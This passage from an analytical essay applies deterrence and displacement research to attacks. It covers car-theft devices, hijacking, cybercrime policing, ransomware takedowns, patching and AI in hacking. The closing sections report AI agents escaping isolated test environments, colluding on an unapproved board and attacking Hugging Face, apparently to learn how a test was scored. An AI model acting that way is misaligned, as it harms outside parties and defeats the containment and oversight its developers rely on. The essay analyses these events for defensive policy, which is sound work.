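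Chalfin and McCrary also report considerable evidence that crime falls when people can get attractive legal jobs. In the attacker's formula, a good job raises the value of staying at home, which the examples set at zero. Tyler writes that rewards influence employees more than penalties do. A government could therefore offer skilled people well-paid legal work without having to attribute any attacks, but this would do nothing about those who attack out of hatred.

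The estimates of how much police deter crime are harder to apply to other kinds of attack. They come from crimes that happen thousands of times a year in places where officers can stand and arrest the people they see, which they cannot do with hackers abroad. Potential burglars hear about arrests from people they know and can form some idea of the risk. If a type of attack has happened only twice, nobody has much idea of the risk, so attackers will judge it from publicity or their own confidence.

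A city can also tolerate the crimes that deterrence fails to prevent. If 13% fewer people commit robberies, the city is much better off. But suppose 100 people would each attempt an attack that could kill millions, and each attempt has a 3% chance of success. Discouraging 13 of them would lower the chance that at least one succeeds only from 95% to 93%.

The people deterred by punishment may be the less dangerous ones. Goncalves and Mello found that the drivers most likely to receive heavy fines from officers reoffended most often and responded least to those fines. They estimate that giving the heavy fines to the drivers who respond most could cut reoffending by 4 to 7%, but those drivers pose the least risk. Speeding is very different from mass murder, but if the same pattern holds for attackers, punishment will reduce their number by a larger proportion than it reduces the danger.

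A company whose AI service refuses dangerous requests could test whether the research on ordinary crime applies to its users. It could warn a random half of its new users, prominently and truthfully, that it reports such requests to the police with the user's identity. It would refuse the requests from both halves, so any difference between them would come from the fear of punishment rather than the chance of success. Many of these requests would come from curious people, so the company should separately count users who rephrase their request and try again after a refusal. If one user in 10,000 does that, the company would need about a million users to reliably detect whether the warning halves that rate. If the warning deters only the curious, the research does not apply to persistent users, who matter most.

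## Whether defences discourage attackers or send them elsewhere

A burglar who finds one house locked may go home, or he may try the house next door. Denial reduces total harm only if blocked attackers give up or do less damage wherever they go. Criminologists use the term "displacement" for a move to another target, place or method. Some of the best measurements of displacement come from car theft, because registries and insurers record the model and age of each stolen car. Most car thieves are also dispersed attackers.

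### A lock on every new car

An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief cannot start the engine by joining wires. European Union law made the device compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this rule as a natural experiment in the Netherlands, because whether the rule covered a car depended on when it was built rather than how often thieves took it. The study followed 24 models from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers had made the device standard in different models in different years, so the comparison could allow for each car's model, age and year of manufacture, and for the general trend in theft.

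Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that the engine immobiliser cut a car's theft risk by 72%. Part of this estimate reflects thieves turning to older cars, whose theft rate rose by 26%. Allowing for this, they report a net reduction of 46%. They read differences in logarithms directly as percentages, which exaggerates large falls. Converted, the three figures are about 51%, 30% and 37%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net estimate of 40%. For older cars, the data are consistent with anything from almost no rise in thefts to a rise of about two-thirds.

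The net reduction in thefts also depends on how many cars have the device, which a single figure doesn't show. If thieves take cars with the device 40% less often than before and other cars 30% more often, total thefts fall by only 5% when half of all cars have it, but by a third when 90% do. By 2010 almost 90% of Dutch cars had it, compared with about a third of cars in the United States. Displacement to old cars was therefore mainly a problem during the transition, and it shrank as owners scrapped those cars.

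The device discouraged some thieves much more than others. It cut thefts of small, cheap cars about twice as much as thefts of other cars, although thieves had taken the most expensive models about four times as often as the cheapest. According to police investigators, joyriders and people who want a ride home after a night out look for an easy car, and many give up when they can't find one, while professionals who steal cars to sell them have more reason to persist. Some took keys from showrooms, restaurant coats or the owners' homes, and about ten years after the device appeared, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

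Motorcycle thefts fell throughout the period, which suggests that few car thieves switched to motorcycles, though some switching could have occurred even as the total fell. Preventing one car theft required fitting 34 cars with immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700 in total. Van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the social cost of a theft, so the benefits of the rule requiring immobilisers exceeded its cost even after allowing for displacement.

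### A device thieves cannot see

Thieves could usually tell an old Dutch car from a new one, because number plates showed roughly when the owner had registered it. They cannot tell whether a car has LoJack, a radio transmitter the size of a pack of cards hidden somewhere inside it. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow the signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack and about 60% of stolen cars overall.

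Thieves can't see which cars have LoJack, a hidden tracking device, so an owner's car is no less likely to be stolen than others nearby, and any fall in theft benefits everyone who parks there. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) studied 57 large American cities from 1981 to 1994, as the service reached some of them. Car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available, while other crimes did not change appreciably. In central cities, every three devices prevented about one theft a year. Buyers and their insurers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so people bought far fewer devices than would have been best for the city.

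This happened even though only about 2% of cars had the device five years after it reached a city. The lecture slides *Lojack*, from a course at the University of Notre Dame, explain how so few devices could have an effect. If 3% of cars have a transmitter, a workshop that dismantles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one with a transmitter, and a workshop that dismantles 100 has a 95% chance. The signal then leads the police to the workshop. In Los Angeles, LoJack led to the breakup of 53 such workshops.

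Someone who steals only one car runs just a 3% risk of choosing one with a LoJack transmitter. Sparse, hidden coverage therefore works against people who attack often, or who depend on a business that handles many attacks, but it would do little against a thousand unconnected people who each attack once. LoJack also combines denial with punishment. The thief loses the car, and the police were three times as likely to make an arrest when a stolen car had the device. Ayres and Levitt's result does not show that a hidden lock would work as well without police involvement.

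### The same device, advertised

In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack in selected new models from 2001, but only in four states. Its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves could avoid the protected cars. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, analysed every theft that Mexican insurers recorded from 1999 to 2004. He compared thefts in each group of cars with earlier thefts in the same group, allowing for the trend in each state.

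Thefts of the Ford models protected by LoJack fell by 48%, from 247 a year to 128. In states without LoJack, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 cars a year, which offset 18% of the thefts prevented. The rise was concentrated in the nearest states, within 320 kilometres, where the risk to those models rose by 156%. Thefts of other makes and models showed no clear change anywhere. Gonzalez-Navarro infers that thieves were supplying a market in stolen parts, where a buyer who needs a part for a Ford Windstar can't use one from another car.

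| Protection | Could thieves tell which cars had it? | Theft of protected cars | Theft of unprotected cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immobiliser, Netherlands | Mostly, from the car's age | About 40% lower | About 30% higher for older cars, though imprecise |
| LoJack, United States | No | Fell along with all other cars | Fell |
| LoJack in Fords, Mexico | Yes, from the advertising | 48% lower | 52% higher for the same models in other states, no clear change for other models |

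*Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro 2008), an earlier version of the study, contains a simple model of why hidden and advertised devices have opposite effects on other people's cars. If thieves know only that some share of cars has a transmitter, every similar car carries the same risk, but if they can recognise the protected cars, they take others instead. The two versions also show how fragile estimates of displacement are. The earlier one used a different method and a longer period, and concluded that thieves replaced most of the prevented thefts, compared with 18% in the later version.

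### Metal detectors and the hijackers' aims

From 5 January 1973, American airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. Because the rule covered every airline in the country, a hijacker could not avoid it by choosing another carrier. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist Landes counted 124 hijackings and attempts on American aircraft from 1968 to 1972, one in 1973 and ten in the following three years.

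Other things changed at the same time. In February 1973 Cuba, the main destination, agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. The share of hijackers caught within a year had already risen from 15% in 1968 to 60% in 1972, and courts had begun to impose sentences averaging nearly 30 years. Hijackings outside the United States also fell, from about 35 a year to 14, a drop of 60% compared with 89% for American aircraft. Landes tested whether hijacking was a worldwide fad by adding foreign hijackings to his statistical model, and found that the risk of capture still mattered much more.

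Landes estimated that without mandatory searches, and with the risk of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings by the end of 1976. In an earlier version of the study, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (1977), he put the extra spending on searches at $194 million over four years, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking deterred, without counting the passengers' time.

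Many of these hijackers had few alternatives. In 1969, 96% of them were trying to reach Cuba, and attacking another kind of target would not have got them there. A political group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners, however, can take hostages almost anywhere. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) studied how security measures changed the time between hijacking attempts, using 1,101 attempts around the world from 1931 to 2003. New attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints. But when they separated hijackers by purpose, the measures had significantly reduced only the hijackings without a terrorist aim.

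This fits the view that people with a fixed political aim look for a way round defences, but it does not test that view directly, because Landes, like Dugan and colleagues, counted only hijackings. If a group had given up on aircraft and seized an embassy instead, the figures would have shown a success for airport security. To detect such a switch, a researcher would have to count bombings, kidnappings and other attacks by the same groups before and after airports installed metal detectors.

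### When a blocked attacker moves on

Whether an attacker moves or gives up depends on his next-best option. The baseline attacker expects to gain 10 from attacking a clinic. Better protection that cuts his chance of success there from 3% to 2% reduces his expected gain to zero. If he could win the same prize at a nearby school with a 2.5% chance of success, he would expect to gain 5, so he would attack the school instead. If his chance there were only 1.5%, he would expect to lose 5, so he would give up. Protecting the clinics therefore pushes attacks onto the schools only if attacking schools was already profitable.

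The model explains the main results. For a joyrider, an old car was nearly as good as a new one, but the supply of old cars ran out. For a Mexican parts thief, the same Ford in the next state was a good substitute, but another make was not. A hidden device makes every option worse. Someone with a political aim usually has more options, because many different attacks can serve the same purpose.

The model leaves out the effort of switching to another way of offending. Van Ours and Vollaard argue that offenders learn one way of offending and that learning another takes time and money, so displacement is often limited when it happens at all. They cite Guerette and Bowers's 2009 review of situational crime prevention, which means making particular places and things harder to attack. The argument probably applies better to a car thief with one skill than to an organisation that can recruit people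 with other skills.

### Attackers whom a working defence does not discourage

Even when attackers have nowhere else to go, they may take a long time to learn that a defence works. Suppose a new defence is perfect, but a would-be attacker still expects a 3% chance of success, as firmly as if he had seen three successes in 100 attempts. Each failure lowers his estimate. If attacking stops being worthwhile at 2%, he will give up only after 50 failures. If 1,000 such people have one chance each and don't learn of one another's failures, all of them will try. If every failure were public, they would stop after about 50 attempts in total.

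Defenders gain by publicising failed attacks, as Ford's dealers did by publicising the tracking device, provided that they do not reveal how to get past the defence. Hijackers learned from the news. In a 1986 study that Dugan and colleagues describe, Holden found that each successful hijacking of an American aircraft for transport led to 0.75 further attempts on average, and each successful hijacking for ransom led to two. Failed hijackings did not lead to more attempts. A defence can therefore prevent imitation as well as the attack itself, but only if success is rare enough not to make the news.

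Some people also value the attempt itself. They may want attention, or want to frighten a community, or think that dying in a cause is worthwhile whatever the result. The attacker's formula needs another term for them:

pB + V − c − qS > 0

where V is what the attacker gets from trying, even if he fails. If V is 25 and the attempt costs 20, he attacks when the chance of success is zero. No defence can discourage him, though it can stop him. A 10% risk of a punishment worth 50 would cancel his remaining gain of 5, so for such a person punishment may work where denial cannot. If he expects to die or wants a trial as a stage, S is close to zero or even negative, and only a smaller V would change his mind, for example because newspapers give failed attackers less coverage.

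People who seem irrational are not necessarily in this group. Courts committed 15 of the 60 hijackers arrested before 1973 to mental institutions, and two of the 12 arrested from 1973 to 1976. These numbers are small, but Landes points out that the share should have risen if mentally ill hijackers had been harder to deter.

Car thieves had to learn to beat the immobiliser on real cars, at some expense and risk, but an attacker who can buy or download the defended product can test it at home as often as he likes. His first real attempt then has a good chance of success, and the police cannot arrest him for failures that nobody saw. Uniform protection leaves thieves no easy targets, but Van Ours and Vollaard warn that it also invites offenders to concentrate on beating one device. A universal defence therefore needs regular renewal, because a single method that beats it will open every target.

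### Who would bear the attacks that d/acc displaces

Buterin's programme includes both universal defences and defences that protect only the people who adopt them. The table sorts some of his examples. Its last column is inferred from the car studies because nobody has measured displacement for most of these technologies.

| Defence | Whom it protects | Who might face displaced attacks |
|---|---|---|
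| Repairs that reach every copy of a browser automatically | All its users | People whose devices no longer receive repairs |
| Security chips in phones | Owners of phones that have one | Owners of older and cheaper phones |
| Home solar power and satellite internet | Households that buy them | Households that rely on the public networks |
| Clean indoor air | Everyone in the building, and others if it slows an outbreak | People in buildings without it, if the attacker chooses the place |
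| Reader-written corrections | Readers of the social network that uses them | Readers of other networks |
| Warnings about scams | People who receive them | People who do not |

Home solar power may not displace attacks. Each household that can manage without the grid makes an attack on it slightly less damaging, which helps the people who still depend on it. Security chips look more like the Dutch immobiliser, because they arrive with new products and people who keep a phone for ten years wait longest for protection. Those owners are likely to be poorer, and many live in countries where the police can do little for them.

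Displacement also affects which defences people buy. LoJack is a clear example of Nielsen's point that markets supply too little protection. Visible locks have the opposite problem, because buyers pay partly to send the thief to a neighbour, which is worth nothing to the neighbourhood as a whole. Left to themselves, customers will tend to spend too much on defences that divert attacks and too little on those that reduce them. A fund that supports defensive technology could therefore ask whether each proposed defence would make people who do not adopt it safer or less safe.

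D/acc relies mainly on voluntary adoption, but in the Netherlands a law requiring engine immobilisers closed off the easy targets. Van Ours and Vollaard expect that thieves would have kept easy targets for longer if immobilisers had been optional. Such a law needs much less central power than surveillance because it applies to a few dozen manufacturers and requires no information about drivers. It fits d/acc better than most regulation, though whoever writes the standard still decides what every manufacturer must build.

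Hidden defences, such as decoy computers that look like ordinary targets but exist only to record intruders, could also suit the programme. If 3% of the apparent clinics on a network were decoys, someone who attacked 50 of them at random would have a 78% chance of hitting at least one decoy, as in the car example. The design could be public as long as the locations were secret. Somebody would have to keep the list of locations and act on the recordings, so decoys, unlike repairs, depend on attribution.

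### Measuring displacement

Many evaluations compare protected targets with unprotected ones, but displacement makes that comparison misleading. Suppose 100 clinics suffer 50 attacks a year and 100 similar clinics suffer another 50. After the first group installs a new defence, it suffers 30 attacks and the second group 70. A researcher who compares the groups will see 40 fewer attacks among the protected clinics, though the total has not changed. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided this mistake by comparing each group with its own past, which works only if nothing else changed at the same time.

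A trial with different levels of coverage would be better. A government could randomly assign regions to have the defence in every clinic, in half of them or in none. If the unprotected clinics in the half-covered regions suffer more attacks than clinics in regions with no coverage, the defence is displacing attacks. If they suffer fewer, it is protecting them too, as LoJack did. The regions would need to be far enough apart that attackers do not move between them. In Mexico that meant several hundred kilometres. No distance is enough for attackers who can strike from anywhere, so researchers would have to track the total number of attacks over time.

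The count should also include attacks by other methods and weigh each attack by the harm it does. In Mexico, thieves committed 22 extra thefts elsewhere for every 119 that the device prevented, so displacement would have cancelled the gain only if each extra theft did more than five times as much harm as each prevented one. That is unlikely when thieves take the same kind of car in another state, but more plausible when blocked hijackers turn to bombs, or when a thief who can no longer hot-wire a car breaks into a house for the keys. A short study would miss some of these changes in method, since Dutch thieves took about ten years to beat the immobiliser.

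These designs don't work for attacks that happen only a few times in a decade, because a region with no attacks may be well defended or merely lucky. For such rare attacks, researchers can instead study the attempts that defenders detect, such as orders for restricted materials that a supplier refused, and check whether the buyer then tried another supplier.

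## Cyberattacks as AI spreads the means

Cybercrime is useful for studying deterrence because it happens every day, whereas attacks that happen a few times a decade provide little evidence. Its attackers are already dispersed, since the police know few hackers in advance and many work from abroad. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects some of AI's largest and earliest effects to come in cybersecurity, because developers can train AI on the same digital tasks that hackers and defenders perform.

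### One charge for every 900 offences

In the year to March 2025, the authorities in England and Wales recorded 55,576 offences under the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against hacking. According to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, the police closed 61 cases with a charge or court summons, about one for every 900 offences. Among ordinary crimes with a victim, such as theft and assault, 6.3% led to a charge, more than 50 times the rate for hacking. A year earlier, the police charged suspects in 147 hacking cases out of 40,832 offences, or one in 280.

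These figures probably understate police performance slightly. The Home Office compares the charges made in a year with the offences recorded in that year, although an investigation can take longer. London's Metropolitan Police also had trouble submitting its data, so the true number of charges is probably above 61. But even three times as many charges would mean only one for every 300 recorded offences, and many victims never report an attack.

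The baseline attacker from the earlier examples gains 10 on average. If his risk of punishment is one in 900, he would stop only if the punishment meant a loss of more than about 9,000. If he counts a year in prison as a loss of 50, that would take a sentence of more than 180 years.

Most cases fail for lack of evidence. A national bureau first removes reports that offer no promising line of enquiry, and it passed only 2,202 hacking offences to police forces that year. Of the 4,667 hacking cases the forces closed, about two-thirds ended without a suspect. In another 587, they had a suspect and a cooperative victim but too little evidence. More detectives would help only if there is evidence that nobody has had time to look for.

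Fraud figures give some reason to think that enforcement effort affects the number of charges. The bureau sent the police twice as many fraud cases as the year before, and charges rose by 49% to 5,530. Over the same period, hacking referrals fell by 35% and hacking charges by 59%. One year of data can't show that the referrals caused these changes, since many charges came from older cases. Even after the rise, there was only one fraud charge for every 220 offences.

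Police staffing has not kept up with fraud and hacking. IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026) reports a calculation by the law firm Forbes Solicitors that these offences rose by 88% in five years while the number of specialist staff rose by 31%. Each member of staff now has 448 offences to deal with, about 137 more than in 2020 according to Sims's *Cyber crime rates "growing three times faster than policing numbers"*, so staff time per offence has fallen by about 30%. This is the enforcement swamping that Kleiman described, but restoring the 2020 ratio would still leave each person with more than 300 offences.

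German police do better with offenders inside the country. In 2024 they recorded 131,391 cybercrimes committed from within Germany and solved just under a third, according to heise online's *Crime statistics*. They also recorded 201,877 committed from abroad, and if they solved none of those, their overall rate would be about 13%. The German and British rates are hard to compare, because the German category includes computer fraud and solving a case doesn't always lead to a charge. In Austria, the number of cases rose in 2025 and the share solved fell slightly, according to the federal police (Bundeskriminalamt, 2026).

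### What takedowns have done to ransomware

Punishing hackers one at a time is so difficult that police forces increasingly attack the services hackers share. Their main target is ransomware, where criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand money. Many ransomware groups work as franchises, with a core team supplying the software and recruits carrying out the attacks.

Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, first struck in May 2024 at targets including the malware families Bumblebee and TrickBot. Both were active enough a year later for the police to strike them again, according to a 2025 column in Lawfare. The columnist welcomed the repeated strikes but doubted that many of the operators would face trial while Russia sheltered them.

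Russia may not shelter all of these criminals. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about hackers, describes high-profile arrests by Russian agencies after Operation Endgame. Those agencies had usually left such criminals alone. The arrests are some evidence that outside pressure can raise the risk to criminals inside a haven, though Russian officials may also have had their own reasons.

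Elsewhere, arrest is more likely. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* reports that groups now recruit in many countries where American and European police can make arrests or get legal help. On his news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs linked the administrator of the ransomware group Qilin to a man in St Petersburg by following a decade of small mistakes, but identifying a suspect in Russia does not by itself bring him to court. In the same month, Krebs reported arrests in the case of the extortion group ShinyHunters, whose suspected leader is a teenager from Amman.

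Breached.company (2026) lists operations that led to 94, 201 and 276 arrests, and counts 771 arrests in the first half of 2026. It also counts 4,217 ransomware attacks by 146 active groups in those months, and concludes that the criminal market kept growing. The site is minor and its arrest total includes people who ran telephone scams, so the total is better evidence of police effort than of results.

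One operation resembles the earlier example of the launderer. *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FBI, Europol and other agencies seized the website of AudiA6, a service that laundered cryptocurrency for ransomware groups, and arrested suspects. According to Breached.company, the service laundered €336 million. The fee thieves pay for laundering would show whether the operation worked. If the fee rises and stays high, every thief who used such services earns less, but if it returns to its old level within a few months, somebody has replaced AudiA6.

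The best evidence on what ransomware earns comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports its finding that payments fell by 8% to $820 million in 2025, although Chainalysis expects to find more and thinks the total may pass $900 million. The number of victims rose by half, and the share who paid fell from 63% to 29%. That share was 79% in 2022, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*.

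The average income from each victim therefore fell by about 39%, or by a third if the total reaches $900 million. Chainalysis attributes this partly to better preparation, since victims who can restore their own files have less reason to pay. Such resilience works here against thieves as well as vandals, because the thief has not yet been paid. Chainalysis also credits police action against operators and launderers, and its figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

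Falling income has not discouraged attackers as a group, perhaps because attacks are still lucrative. Even $820 million split among the 85 groups that Chainalysis counts would average almost $10 million each. The median payment also rose from $12,738 to $59,556, so groups that attack smaller victims may earn more than before, while the largest ransoms become rarer. Victims' refusal to pay may be part of the reason attacks have increased, since a group that earns less from each break-in has to break in more often to maintain its income.

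Chainalysis also found that large groups had splintered into many small ones in 2025. This is the opposite of what one of the tests in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* would count as success. In that paper, Healey and Jain (2025) expect successful defence to cut criminals' profits, drive small groups out of business and leave a few larger ones. Police pressure may have broken up the large groups, but closing a small group prevents fewer attacks. If all attacks came from equally active groups, closing one of five would remove a fifth of the attacks, while closing one of 85 would remove about 1%.

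In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, Herczeg and colleagues propose judging an operation by its severity, its scope, how long its effects last and what it signals to others. They also separate the effect on one group from the effect on ransomware as a whole. By that standard, Endgame hurt its targets for a time. The 50% rise in victims suggests that it did much less to ransomware overall, though nobody knows how many victims there would have been without it.

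Governments need one another's help to sustain such operations, and that cooperation may be losing some momentum. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the United States launched in 2021, now has 76 member countries and organisations. Its October 2026 summit ended without a joint statement, unlike its earlier meetings, according to *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pérez-Alonso, 2026).

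### Repairs against exploits

When a software maker announces a flaw and releases a repair, attackers start working out how to exploit the flaw while defenders start installing the repair. Healey and Jain collected figures from several security companies on how fast each side moves. Google found that attackers began to exploit newly announced flaws after 63 days in 2018 and after five days in 2023. Cobalt, which tests clients' security by trying to break in, found that the median time to fix a serious flaw fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2024.

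Healey and Jain treat the faster attacks as a good sign, because attackers have to hurry when their victims patch sooner. A rough model helps check this. Suppose the same fraction of the clinics that are still vulnerable installs the patch each day. The first two rows of the table use the measured figures, and the others are hypothetical.

| Case | Attacks begin after | Median time to repair | Clinics still open when attacks begin | Average time a clinic is open to attack |
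|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of 2017–18 | 63 days | 112 days | 68% | 109 days |
| Pace of 2023–24 | 5 days | 37 days | 91% | 49 days |
| Attacks begin at once | 0 days | 37 days | 100% | 53 days |
| Automatic updates | 5 days | 3 days | 31% | about 1 day |
| Automatic updates, attacks begin at once | 0 days | 3 days | 100% | 4 days |

Clinics are more likely than in 2018 to be vulnerable when attacks begin, but the average clinic is exposed for less than half as long. People can cite the first figure to argue that defenders are losing or the second to argue that they are gaining, but the length of exposure matters more for total harm.

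If AI lets attackers exploit a flaw on the day it is announced, clinics that take 37 days to repair it are exposed for only about four more days, because nearly all of them were vulnerable anyway. Faster repair makes a much bigger difference. With a median repair time of three days, a clinic is vulnerable for about four days even if attackers start at once.

Defenders do better in the model than in reality. Google's and Cobalt's figures come from different sets of flaws and companies, and repairs do not arrive at a steady rate. Healey's earlier article cites research in which defenders gained ground just after a repair came out and then slowed down, so attackers regained the advantage in the long run. If 5% of clinics never install the repair, attackers will be able to find them for years with automatic search.

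Quick repair also does nothing for the first victims of a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix. Google found that zero-days made up about 70% of the flaws under active attack in 2023, up from 62% in 2020. Defenders can reduce these only by writing software with fewer flaws. About 70% of the flaws that Microsoft fixes are mistakes in how a program handles memory, and some newer programming languages prevent such mistakes automatically. Google has halved the number of these mistakes in Android, its phone operating system. Shared defences like this protect even people who never install anything themselves.

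Healey and Jain report that organisations once needed more than 400 days to discover an intruder and now need about a dozen. The share of applications free of the most common serious mistakes rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025.

None of this has reduced the damage. Companies report about 6.5 times as many incidents each quarter as in 2008, and the median loss is 15 times as large. Some of the increase must come from better reporting and from businesses that now do everything online. The harm has also shifted toward small businesses, which are twice as likely to suffer an incident as in 2008, while the largest companies are a third less likely. This is consistent with displacement, though small businesses have also become more dependent on computers. Small businesses gain most from automatic repairs because they rely on whatever their suppliers build in, whereas large companies can hire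 their own experts.

### What AI gives each side

In May 2026 Google reported the first known case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sees this as the start of a collapse in the time, money and skill such attacks require. One case is not enough to show how often AI can do this, but if such attacks become common, quick repairs will discourage attackers less, as in the earlier example of the cheap tool.

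Spyware makers exploited more zero-days in 2025 than any government did, and the United States uses sanctions to try to make them unprofitable. The Atlantic Council concludes that this punishment hurts a company less when its costs are lower, because it can survive on fewer customers. Packaged tools for breaking into phones have also reached criminal groups that could not have built them.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) illustrates the fall in cost with research on breaking codes. A small team of experts might spend a million dollars to produce one promising idea that is still unlikely to work. AI systems could produce and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. These figures are rough guesses, and most of the thousand ideas would be worse than the experts' one. But when it is easy to check whether an idea works,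 a tiny chance of success per attempt is enough to justify trying. Attempts to break into a computer are easy to check because the intruder quickly finds out whether he is in.

In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that governments have seldom achieved lasting strategic effects through hacking because they could not predict what an operation would do, had to work through complicated secrecy rules and lacked enough experts. He expects AI to relieve mainly the shortage of experts. A lack of experts may always have been the main limit on criminal groups, which need no security clearances and can accept unpredictable results.

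Fixing software flaws does not stop attacks that rely on deceiving people. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), by Coveware, a company that helps extortion victims, warns senior partners at law firms about one such campaign, in which criminals study their web pages and then approach them personally by phone and email. Coveware expects the campaign to affect most of America's 100 largest law firms before it ends. The company has a commercial interest in such warnings, though it says it dislikes giving them. AI could let criminals target many more people individually.

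AI also helps defenders. SentinelOne, a security company, says its automated system detected and contained an attack that used a zero-day. Software makers can search their own code for flaws with the same models that attackers use, and AI developers can help by giving them new models first.

The benefit of such early access depends on how quickly repairs reach clinics. Suppose a new model finds a flaw that older ones missed, and the software maker issues a repair at once. If attackers get an equally good model 90 days later, and the median repair time is 37 days, about 18% of clinics are still vulnerable. With a 30-day head start, 57% are. With automatic updates, hardly any are vulnerable in either case. Early access for a few software makers can therefore protect thousands of clinics that never use the model, but only if the repairs reach them.

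The head start that defenders get from early access to a model ends when somebody publishes a similarly capable model that anyone can download and run. Generous and colleagues consider such open models not far behind those of the leading companies, and they call the safeguards on AI models "notoriously brittle". A company can also misjudge whom to trust with early access. Since each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed, defenders need a head start with each new one.

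### Who gains when both sides have AI

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology at Cornell University, argued before current AI systems existed that hacking does not favour attackers in general. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she attributes most successful attacks to defenders' poor management and attackers' simple goals, such as stealing files, which is easier than keeping a whole network in order. The attacker's advantage shrinks when the goal is complicated.

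Her example is Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment. She estimates that it cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months. The attackers needed to know how engineers ran the machinery, and much of that knowledge was not stored on any computer. AI would not remove this obstacle, because it cannot read unrecorded knowledge.

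Healey objects that Stuxnet was an exceptionally elaborate operation and a poor guide to ordinary attacks. The objection is fair for crime, because a thief who wants a clinic's files or money has the kind of simple goal that Slayton thinks favours attackers. Her argument is more reassuring about power stations and factories, where dispersed attackers would have to learn how the equipment works before they could damage it as they intended.

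Her emphasis on organisation also suggests that AI will help defenders least in putting repairs into use. An AI model can find a flaw and write a repair in minutes, but a hospital still has to test the repair, approve it and restart its machines. An attacker whose program crashes can try again, whereas a faulty update that stops a hospital's equipment harms patients. Lohn lists nine standard arguments that attackers have the advantage, including the need for reliability and the burden of bureaucracy, and nine that defenders do, including that they design their own networks and can watch them. He concludes that AI will help each side in some ways and that no single answer covers all of hacking. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that equal growth on both sides eventually favours defenders of software also assumes that defenders act on what they find.

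In September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had broken out onto the open internet over the summer, Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, interviewed security experts who thought the alarm had gone too far. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne took the break-ins seriously but complained that people were using them to support poorly reasoned predictions of disaster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the swarm would work, survive or escape the police.

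Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that a leading model couldn't copy itself and run anywhere, because such models need extremely expensive computers that exist almost only in data centres. His argument is strong for today's best models but will weaken as less capable models that run on ordinary machines improve. It also doesn't cover an agent that attacks other people's computers while running in its developer's data centre.

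The sceptics mostly dispute the prediction that AI will take over the internet. They do not dispute that crime is growing, and their arguments are consistent with Healey and Jain's figures on losses. Matt Hartman, a former American cyber defence official, told Johnson that companies can monitor their agents, restrict what they are allowed to do and detect unusual behaviour, though this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. Whether defenders gain therefore depends more on how many organisations use such tools than on what the best tools can do, and the small businesses in Healey and Jain's figures have the worst record.

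### When the attacker is a program

The most serious break-in of that summer happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

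The attacker's formula applies oddly to these agents. The benefit, B, was a better test result. The cost of trying, c, was close to zero for them because OpenAI paid for the computers. The severity of punishment, S, had no obvious meaning, since an agent has no money, freedom or reputation to lose. OpenAI can switch an agent off or train its successor differently, but this changes what future agents do without threatening anyone. Generous and colleagues warned in 2025 that a powerful AI outside human control "might be impossible to deter or threaten".

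Denial is also difficult here. An agent loses almost nothing by trying, so only a perfect defence would discourage it, and the defender has to rely on blocking every attempt. This gets harder as the number of agents grows. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent chance of one in 1,000 of getting out of its isolated environment, the chance that at least one got out would be 70%. Agents that share what they learn are more dangerous, because one success can show the others how to get out.

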